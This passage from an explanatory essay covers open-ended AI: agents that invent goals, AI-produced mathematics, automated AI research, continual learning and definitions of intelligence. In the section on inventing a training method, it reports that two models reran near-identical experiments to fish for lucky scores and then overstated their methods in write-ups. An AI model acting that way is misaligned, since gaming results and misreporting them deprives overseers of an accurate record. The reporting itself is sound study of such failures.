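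CURIOUS could choose only from types of goal that its designers had listed. IMAGINE, which Colas and colleagues published in 2020, could make up new ones. The agent acted in a small virtual world, where a simulated companion described in simple sentences what the agent had just done. The agent learned to recognise when a sentence was true, and then recombined the words into goals it had never heard. For example, after learning to "grow" animals by bringing them food or water, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant. At first it brought food to plants too, but it learned through practice that only water worked.

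Hughes and colleagues point out that producing a sequence of goals can itself be an open-ended process. IMAGINE could produce only a limited number of goals because it built them from a fixed set of words and a simple grammar. Language models remove much of that limit. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the building game Minecraft, used a language model to propose each new task based on what it could already do, and stored working solutions as programs for later use. Its goals could be anything expressible in words, but the game still limited what it could achieve.

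These agents partly answer the complaint that machines only pursue goals that people give them, since their designers did not choose watering plants as a goal. But the designers did choose the rule that agents pick goals by learning progress, and the agents cannot change that rule. People may not be able to change what drives their own curiosity either.

### Systems that invent tasks and programs

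Other systems generate problems as well as train the learner. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross rough ground. It makes small random changes to the terrain, keeps the new terrains that are neither too easy nor too hard, and pairs each with a walker. Occasionally it also tries walkers on one another's terrain. Some walkers learned this way to cross difficult terrains that the researchers could not get a walker to cross by training it there directly. The useful intermediate steps did not look like steps towards the final task, so no one would have planned them. But POET can vary only certain obstacles, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to run out of novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain those obstacles allow.

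AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, generates programs. People give it a starting program and a program that scores candidates. A language model suggests changes, the scoring program tests them, and the model builds on the best candidates in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires.

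Systems from 2026 have extended this approach to AI research. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks for training speed and efficient code. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* discusses TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that keeps training a model while it works on a problem. TTT-Discover made one of the calculations in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human code. The experts who had set the task said that its strategy was similar to that of the best humans but better executed. The article contrasts such gains with Muon, a deeper idea for training networks that people developed, which cut the time for a standard training run by 21%.

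| System | What it generates | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Goals and ways to reach them | The world, the actions and the language of goals |
| POET | Terrains and walkers | The kinds of obstacle and the test of difficulty |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The problem and the scoring program |
| Recursive's system | Ideas, code and experiments | The target objective |

The newer systems produce far more useful things than the older ones, but their goals are not more open-ended. POET has no final goal, while AlphaEvolve and Recursive's system optimize a metric that somebody chose. That trade is sensible for a company with a specific metric to improve. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI research agents, also has them work against fixed verifiers.

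### Cumulative culture

People do not invent much from scratch either. Most new ideas are small changes to what others have passed on, and because people keep the changes that work, knowledge builds up over generations. Researchers call this cumulative culture. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees and of three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, and the children who did more of this got further.

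The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues see language models as part of this process. In their view, a model is a cultural technology like writing or the library, which passes on what people have found out but doesn't find things out itself. Children, they argue, look for the truth about the world and can therefore innovate. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this by giving children, adults and language models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot with a round base or an irrelevant object. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. GPT-4, the best of the models, chose it about 76% of the time, and the others did considerably worse.

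A nine-point gap between small children and a 2023 model is weak evidence for a difference in kind. Gopnik's argument about the source of knowledge is stronger, since a model trained only to predict text would depend on what people had written. This describes pretraining quite well, but not a model that tests its own ideas in a sandbox, or AlphaEvolve, which found a matrix method that no one had written down. We credit scientists with discoveries they make using instruments that other people built, so AlphaEvolve can arguably be credited with its method even though people wrote the program that checks its results.

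A sharp distinction between passing on knowledge and innovating is also doubtful for people. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues had chains of people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people did not get better at understanding why. Culture can therefore produce better technology without anyone understanding why it works better. Machines already contribute to human culture, as when Go players improved by studying AlphaGo's moves.

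Science is the clearest example of an open-ended process, but it is the work of a community with libraries, students and arguments. A mathematician raised without these would probably not get beyond arithmetic.

### Mathematics in 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A month earlier OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 groups of problems, *Beijing Daily* reported. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.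 Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

These results rule out the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know, since nobody knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They are much less informative about whether AI can choose what to work on, because people had posed most of the problems, often long ago, and had already decided which ones mattered.

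However, posing problems and solving them are not sharply separate. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. As he tried, he posed himself simpler questions, first about the case of cubes and then about the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences of those are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of fourth and higher powers also gives a constant, which is n! for nth powers. He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood the topic better when he later met it in lessons.

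A long machine proof also requires many intermediate statements that no one had written down before. Claude and the OpenAI model must therefore be able to pose useful questions when working toward a known goal, though Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, so some of the choices were his. No one has shown that the models can find a question worth asking without being given a goal.

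In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. Years of training also taught people to ask new questions. If a machine provides the answer, the community may get the result without the ideas or the training. The medalists also fear that mass-producing true and false statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

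In Hughes and colleagues' terms, this is a worry about learnability. However novel a stream of theorems is, it is no longer open-ended for mathematicians if they cannot learn from it. Seventeen million lines of Lean are certain, but they are close to useless as an explanation for a human reader. Shorter versions and good expositions may follow, as they did with many human proofs, if someone wants to write them.

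Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those, including himself, who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call the second attitude wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully understood, so machine proofs just add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but says it would be strange to blame machines for producing papers very efficiently when universities spent decades rewarding people for the number they published.

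Nguyen is right about individual theorems, but his argument assumes that somebody still understands enough to know which ones to use. Several mathematicians now see this understanding as the human contribution. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give a paper credit only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as choosing the problem and creating concepts. Cai Yunfeng, a researcher interviewed by *Beijing Daily*, says that AI can suggest conjectures but may not be able to judge which problems deserve study. His colleague Zhu Bin adds that a computer can verify a proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to check that the formal version expresses the question they meant.

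Machines have been posing mathematical problems for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that looked for patterns in the numerical properties of networks, discarded those it could refute or already knew, and printed the rest as conjectures. Paul Erdős and other leading mathematicians worked on some of them. Graffiti could only relate properties that Fajtlowicz had given it, and he and his colleagues decided which conjectures to pursue. Producing an unsolved problem is therefore easy compared with creating a new concept or recognising a fruitful question. Current models may be better at these harder tasks than their record shows, because companies have mostly asked them for proofs.

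### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to invention. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. The group judged their methods against a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

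Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for the slower training it caused. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". As with the static screen, random variation was treated as progress, but here the models' own reasoning shows they knew the improvement was not real. In their write-ups, both models then overstated how new and effective their methods were.

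Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could apparently recall the human method from their training data. Astra did best by rebuilding part of it without attribution, while Fable 5.1 tried it but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original.

The test favours people, because Epoch AI compared a few attempts by models with a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human ideas for training methods also fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same computing time. Owen and Bye also expect rapid change, since recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. But the misleading write-ups are a serious weakness for any system meant to choose its own next step, because it needs an accurate record of what has worked.

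Other evidence supports this. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about this kind of evaluation, attributes the agents' difficulties partly to a lack of creativity and judgment.

In both studies, people still supplied the question. The agents had to invent a method or carry out an investigation, which is more open than proving a given theorem, but they did not have to decide that training methods were worth improving. To test whether a system can choose worthwhile questions, researchers would let it pose one and then ask experts, without telling them who had posed it, whether they would spend a year on it. The experts' answers would be provisional, since mathematicians took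 decades to find out how much depended on the Riemann hypothesis.

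## Learning that continues after training

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over a long time without losing the old ones. People do this while they act, with no separate period of training. Most developers freeze a model's weights before release, because further training can damage what the model already knows and they would have to test it again. When models tried to invent training methods for Epoch AI, they had the same weights at the end as at the start. A human researcher who spent a year on that work would get better at it, partly from remembering what failed and partly from practice.

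### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many biscuits a dog will eat. It has one input for whether the dog is large and one for whether it is brown, each 1 or 0, and a weight for each:

$$\text{biscuits} = w_1 \cdot \text{large} + w_2 \cdot \text{brown}$$

Both weights start at 0. Task A consists of large brown dogs, which eat two biscuits each. Both inputs are on, so gradient descent raises the weights equally until each is 1. Task B consists of large white dogs, which eat none. Only w<sub>1</sub> affects the prediction for these dogs, so training lowers w<sub>1</sub> to 0. The network gets task B right, but it now predicts one biscuit for the large brown dogs.

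The network could handle both tasks, since weights of 0 and 2 fit every dog. But training on the white dogs does not raise w<sub>2</sub>. If training repeatedly returns to task A and then to task B, the error on task A after each round falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. Mixing old examples with new ones therefore solves the problem, but it requires keeping the old examples.

Training a neural network on something new can severely damage what it learned before. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a network that learned to add one to small numbers, then lost the ability soon after it began learning to add two. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it also affects language models. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model forgets more when an update changes it more. Even a fact the model retains may not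 be very useful, because models recite newly stored facts more easily than they apply them. Training on varied examples of a fact helps more than repeating it.

Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter for the old task. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did this by adding a penalty to the loss for the new one:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{A})^2$$

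θ<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> is the value of weight i after task A, F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty works badly in the biscuit example because task A depends equally on both weights. A strong penalty keeps w<sub>1</sub> near 1, so the network can't learn task B, while a weak one lets it forget task A. This conflict is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. It is less severe in large networks, because any one task depends very little on many of the weights.

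Continual learning methods already have practical uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines generate too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning.

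### How brains keep old memories

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid catastrophic forgetting by using two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores single episodes quickly. Its patterns of activity overlap very little, so remembering where one parked today need not overwrite yesterday's parking space. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and learns what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates stored episodes, which lets the cortex learn from them gradually, mixed in with older material. This replay helps protect older learning, as alternating between the two groups of dogs does.

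Some of the evidence comes from people with amnesia, such as Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. Afterwards he could hardly form lasting memories of events, but he kept many from long before. Recordings from rodents show replay directly. Dupoux and colleagues describe how cells that fire at particular places become active again when the animal rests, in the original order or in reverse, and much faster than the first time. During sleep, the replayed sequences are often longer and can combine experiences in new ways.

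However, the cortex can apparently absorb new facts quickly when they relate to existing knowledge. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats to associate flavours with places in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout well, they could learn a new pair in a single trial, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it.

People also forget. In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same cues with new words. After 20 rounds with the second list, they still remembered about half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, and it lost the first list almost completely before it had learned the second. Forgetting can also be part of normal development. Young infants can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but between 6 and 12 months they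 get worse at telling foreign sounds apart and better at distinguishing those of their own language.

### Systems A, B and M

According to Dupoux and colleagues, deployed models learn "essentially nothing", so engineers have to select the data, order the training stages and build a new model when the old one no longer fits the world. They argue that a larger training set cannot remove this need because rare cases never run out and conditions keep changing.

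They propose a machine with three parts. System A learns from observation, by predicting what it will see or hear. System B learns from action, by trying things in pursuit of a goal. A gives B a compact description of the world and predictions to plan with, and B's actions produce new data for A. System M, the controller, controls which of them learns, when, and from what.

A household robot might encounter an unfamiliar door handle. As A's prediction errors rose, M would direct the robot's attention to people using the door. Once the predictions improved, M would let B try the handle, with A's predictions ruling out movements that were bound to fail. M would store these attempts in an episodic memory. At night, it would disconnect the camera and motors and replay the attempts so that A and B could keep learning. M receives summary signals instead of images, such as prediction error, uncertainty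 or a low battery, and opens or closes the paths between the other parts.

A and B learn throughout the robot's life, but M's rules stay fixed, as if the robot had inherited them. Dupoux and colleagues want to find these rules by optimising on two levels. A set of numbers φ, comparable to a genome, specifies M and the starting states of the other two systems. In the inner loop, one agent lives and learns:

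$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

Env is the environment. The outer loop compares whole lives and searches for the genome that gives the best one, as measured by a loss over all K steps:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

The drawback is that an entire life provides only one data point for the outer loop. Simulating a million lives of a million steps each would take 10¹² steps, and a million steps would cover only a short childhood.

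Nobody has built this machine. Its inventors call it a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, but parts of it exist. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learned its own model of Go and used it to plan. In 2017, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues trained a controller that decided how long an agent should plan before acting. Both systems worked in narrow settings, using training procedures that engineers had set in advance.

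Under the proposal, people would still write the outer loss and design the environments, so the objective would remain predefined at that level. It also isn't obvious that M should be fixed, since people learn new ways of learning at school. Dupoux and colleagues reply that a fixed controller could support learning from instruction by recognising when someone is teaching and sending that input to A or B. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

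### What deployed systems keep

The weights of most deployed models retain essentially nothing new after training, but the systems that companies build around them can keep information in several ways.

| Method | What the system keeps | For how long | Effect on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The record of the session | Until the session ends or the record gets too long | Can improve performance within the session |
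| Compaction | A summary of the earlier record | Until a later summary leaves something out | Supplies information, with losses |
| Notes and retrieval | Text or programs | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Supplies information and methods, if the software finds the right note |
| Weight updates during use | Changes to some of the model's numbers | Often for one task only | Changes ability while the update lasts |
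| Periodic retraining | What developers choose to train on | Until later training overwrites it | Changes the ability of the next version |

When an agent's history grows too long to fit in its input, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Epoch AI has models play a board game campaign and normally compacts the history at 250,000 tokens, so an agent can keep specific details only by writing notes. Only models in the Claude Fable series have benefited significantly from a higher limit in this game.

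When Claude takes notes, it has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next (Anthropic, *The components of agent memory*, 2026). Anthropic compares agent memory with the work of the hippocampus, and uses a process called dreaming to organise Claude's memory and correct mistakes in it. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, prefers to keep the raw logs and let the agent search them when it has a question, which postpones the decision about what matters until then. In his tests this beat specialised memory systems, and dreaming added nothing for strong models. The result is plausible because a summary can only lose information, but searching gets harder as logs grow.

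Updating a model's weights during use comes closest to what Dupoux and colleagues want. Some systems for solving grid puzzles adapt their weights to each puzzle but then discard the changes, so what they learn from one puzzle doesn't help with the next. *Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) describes a longer-lasting alternative called neural memory, which stores information in numbers that change during use. In the paper's version, users can say in plain language what the memory should learn and what it should ignore.

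Retraining can make a lesson part of the model, but it is slow and selective. If a programmer teaches a model about her company's code during a session, the next version can learn from it only if the model's developers collect the session and train on it.

### Measuring improvement with experience

A system that does well late in a series of tasks may simply have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore compared each system with a copy of itself that started every task afresh. They measured the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

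$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has achieved 25% of the possible improvement. The benchmark covers six areas, including software, poker and disease forecasting. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. A column called "vrf" shows whether a purchase was verified, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Learning these quirks should reduce the number of queries the system needs. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so it has to discard some of what it has learned.

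Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in context. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback, and none learned much from the epidemiological studies, apparently because of misleading correlations. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The difference was clear for some of these systems. For example, GPT-5.4 gained 8% with a notepad it maintained itself, compared with 20% with the full history. But GPT-5.4 did equally well with Mem0, a retrieval system, as with the full history. Claude Code, which compacts its history, reached 23.9% with Sonnet, well within the margin of error of the best result. Each series also had only tens of tasks, which favours keeping the full history.

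Other experiments have found larger benefits from notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights an external memory that stored verdicts on their work and later corrections. One model, Mistral Large, succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

Notes can interfere with one another much as weights do. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent repair code over 12 rounds in which several families of task recurred. An instruction that helped with one family could harm another. Retrieving instructions only for the family they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of trials, this method beat one shared memory by 0.063 and no memory updates by 0.055, so the shared memory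 did slightly worse than no updates. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reports a related effect, in which agents fail at tasks they had previously solved because they have been given more tools, skills or helper agents.

### Notes against weights on returning puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured notes and trained weights on the same scale. It used grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI series, in which a hidden rule turns one pattern of coloured squares into another. Over 200 rounds, each of 25 puzzles came up eight times, in short bursts separated by rests of about 30 rounds. The input was new each time, so a system could reuse the rule but not the answer. The penalty was one point for a wrong answer or a request for another example, and 16 points for failure. Afterwards the researchers froze each system and tested it on the 25 familiar rules and on 100 new ones.

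The table shows how many points each system saved compared with a version whose memory was wiped before every puzzle. Qwen is a small model with 9 billion parameters, and GLM is a stronger one.

| System | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, software replays old examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, trained weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM, told to store and reuse programs | 74% | 7% |
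| GLM, software stores programs automatically | 81% | 5% |

GLM's two small savings on new rules are within the margin of error. Good notes were excellent for remembering known rules, but only training the weights made a model better at discovering rules. The notes did not help either model with discovery, even though the new puzzles used the same basic operations as the old ones.

Some of the failures with notes came from the software that displayed them. Without special instructions, GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the software showed it six notes at a time and chose them without information about the upcoming puzzle. As a result, GLM saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. Better software could fix this, and the 74% result shows how much a few instructions can help.

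The advantage of training also needs qualification, because Qwen had a stronger teacher throughout. It learned by imitating GLM's responses to the situations Qwen got into. In another version of the experiment, GLM wrote notes for Qwen, which saved at most 34% on familiar rules and nothing measurable on new ones. But notes are less help than a teacher who corrects each step. Lenton and colleagues also tried to train Qwen without a teacher and did not succeed.

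Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the software. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the software and 31 in a simpler set-up without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52 with the software, so it must also have improved at the puzzles themselves.

None of these experiments followed a system through weeks of a real job, where lessons accumulate and some go out of date. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the institute's own tasks. Weak continual learning is only one possible reason.

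### Is external memory enough?

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can handle the stability–plasticity dilemma without changing its weights if it uses its memory to take in feedback, refine strategies and resolve contradictions. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because a capable model can carry out almost any procedure that a note describes. Claude Opus 5, for instance, improved at the text games of Learn2Play Bench only when it had a record of its earlier attempts.

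*Position* (2026) argues that developers should distil a model's long-term memory into its weights through slow, infrequent updates, so that the model generalises from experience and doesn't just store it. Complementary learning systems theory gives this role to the cortex.

Henry Molaison's case shows why storing experience may not be enough. Over three days he became much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having done it before. An agent with fixed weights can keep notes on its experience, but it does not retain the effects of practice as he did, so it has to work from the instructions every time.

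For a strong model that needs to know where a file is or how a customer likes her reports, a note is probably all it takes. The evidence that new skills require new weights comes mainly from a small model on puzzles, and it may not carry over to larger ones. The two approaches also work well together. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on how to use a fixed set of notes raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, and that the benefit lasted when the notes changed. (Engram works on AI memory, so it has an interest in the result.)

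### Why developers keep deployed models fixed

Developers test a model before release, for example for dangerous knowledge or a tendency to deceive. The model that passed remains the one in use as long as its weights stay fixed. If they changed every night and the tests took two weeks, the results would always be for a model that was no longer running. Dupoux and colleagues accept that greater freedom to learn makes it harder to guarantee that a system keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest auditing System M and letting people intervene in it.

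Sharing one model among many users adds to the risk. A bad habit that a person picks up from a colleague affects only that person, whereas a single update to a shared model can affect millions of users. Lenton and colleagues warn that something a system retains from one user could reach another. But what one user teaches a system can also help others. When the team's trained version of Qwen learned from two users with different puzzles, its saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40%.

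Even with fixed weights, an agent can behave differently the next day because of a new tool or a bad instruction in its memory. But people can read and delete an instruction, whereas one lesson stored among billions of weights is much harder to find and remove. Periodic retraining lets developers test each version before anyone relies on it, but for months at a time the model cannot update its weights to learn from its own mistakes. Some of the outsourcing that Dupoux and colleagues criticise is therefore a deliberate precaution, and a machine that ran its own training would need another safeguard.

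## Defining intelligence as skill or as the ability to learn

Suppose a person and a language model both score 90% on a reasoning test. The person's score is good evidence that she can handle problems outside the test, but the model's score may be much weaker evidence, because humans and machines learn differently in ways that affect what a test measures.

Suppose a person takes the same test as a model that has read much of the web. The model may have already read the test, or thousands of similar questions with their answers. It also starts with different prior knowledge from the person. There is no agreed way to convert the model's experience, measured in tokens, into the person's years of living and schooling. The test also states the goal, so it cannot show whether either of them could have found a problem worth solving.

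Some definitions of intelligence are based on what a system can do, however it acquired the ability, while others are based on how efficiently it learns. The choice also affects how we compare people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid.

### Why intelligence tests work for people

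In 1905 Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test from 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. Like most tests since, it measured what a person already knew and could do, and testers inferred learning ability from that. If two girls grew up on the same street and went to the same school, and one knows far more words, she is probably better at learning words. This inference depends on a shared background, so it can fail even for people, as when a bright child has had little schooling.

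People who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*. A test with a few dozen questions can therefore give some indication of how well a person would do on thousands of tasks that are not on it.

Neither condition holds for a machine built or trained to answer such questions. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests, and in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a short program that scored around the human average on several IQ tests. These programs were useless outside such puzzles. Their programmers had worked out how to solve the puzzles and written down the rules, but training on similar questions can produce a similarly narrow program without anybody doing so.

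Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe the problem with a standard model of test scores. A person's score on question i is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\, \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where ξ is the hidden ability, α<sub>i</sub> reflects how easy the question is, ε<sub>i</sub> is noise, and λ<sub>i</sub>, the loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the ability. Psychologists estimate the loadings from a sample of people. Remembering a long string of digits, for example, has a positive loading on general ability in people. An ordinary computer can store a billion digits, which tells us nothing about its reasoning, so for computers the loading should be about zero. A test has measurement invariance if equally able members of different groups have the same distribution of scores. Without evidence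 of this, the same score can mean different things for a person and a model.

Models that do well on one AI benchmark often do well on others, but this correlation does not establish that the benchmarks measure intelligence. Sühr and colleagues point out that the common factor may simply be the amount of computation used in pretraining. Average scores can also mislead. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so the same improvement in accuracy adds almost six times as much to the total if it is in law, although having more questions does not make law a better sign of intelligence.

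Even if these objections hold, a model that answers 90% of the questions is good at questions of that kind, but inferring a general ability from its score requires separate evidence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a more favourable view of human tests. It adapts them to ten areas of cognition and defines artificial general intelligence as matching a well-educated adult. Models at the time were strong in areas that depend on knowledge but had severe weaknesses in storing long-term memories. The scores for each area are more informative than the total, 57% for GPT-5, because in models a high score in one area does not imply a decent score in another.

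### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to any agent. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent's policy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.
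- μ is an environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

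A simplified example has only three environments: two simple games of 5 bits each and chess, at 20 bits. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns 1 at chess and nothing in the simple games, so it scores 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A basic learner that always loses at chess but earns 0.6 in each simple game scores 2 × 0.6/32 = 0.0375, nearly 40,000 times as much.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and it may never recover the rewards it misses while learning. The formula therefore gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly. But the score does not depend on how an agent acquired its abilities. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

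The measure is hard to use in practice because no computer can calculate K in general. Confirming that a description is the shortest would require running every shorter program, and some of them never stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates scores by testing agents on a random sample of short programs.

The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem, because changing the machine can reverse a ranking of agents even though it changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an environment where only the first action matters: α leads to the maximum reward and β to none. Some reference machines give this environment a weight of 0.999. Any agent that starts with α then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with β scores below 0.001, whatever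 else it can do. They also proved that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper calls the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Some critics also reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor. A real kitchen takes far more bits to describe than a coin game, so it gets almost no weight, even though most people would rather have a robot that can cook than one that can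 play the coin game.

Finally, reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter explain that if agents controlled their own reward, a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum. An external reward keeps the measure meaningful, but it also means that an agent gets no credit for inventing a worthwhile goal unless doing so brings in more of the reward that somebody else defined.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

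Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong thing to measure because developers can increase it without improving a program's ability to learn. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or give the program practically unlimited practice. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, using only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. It beat some of the best human players, but within days of it opening to the public, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

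Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. With slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

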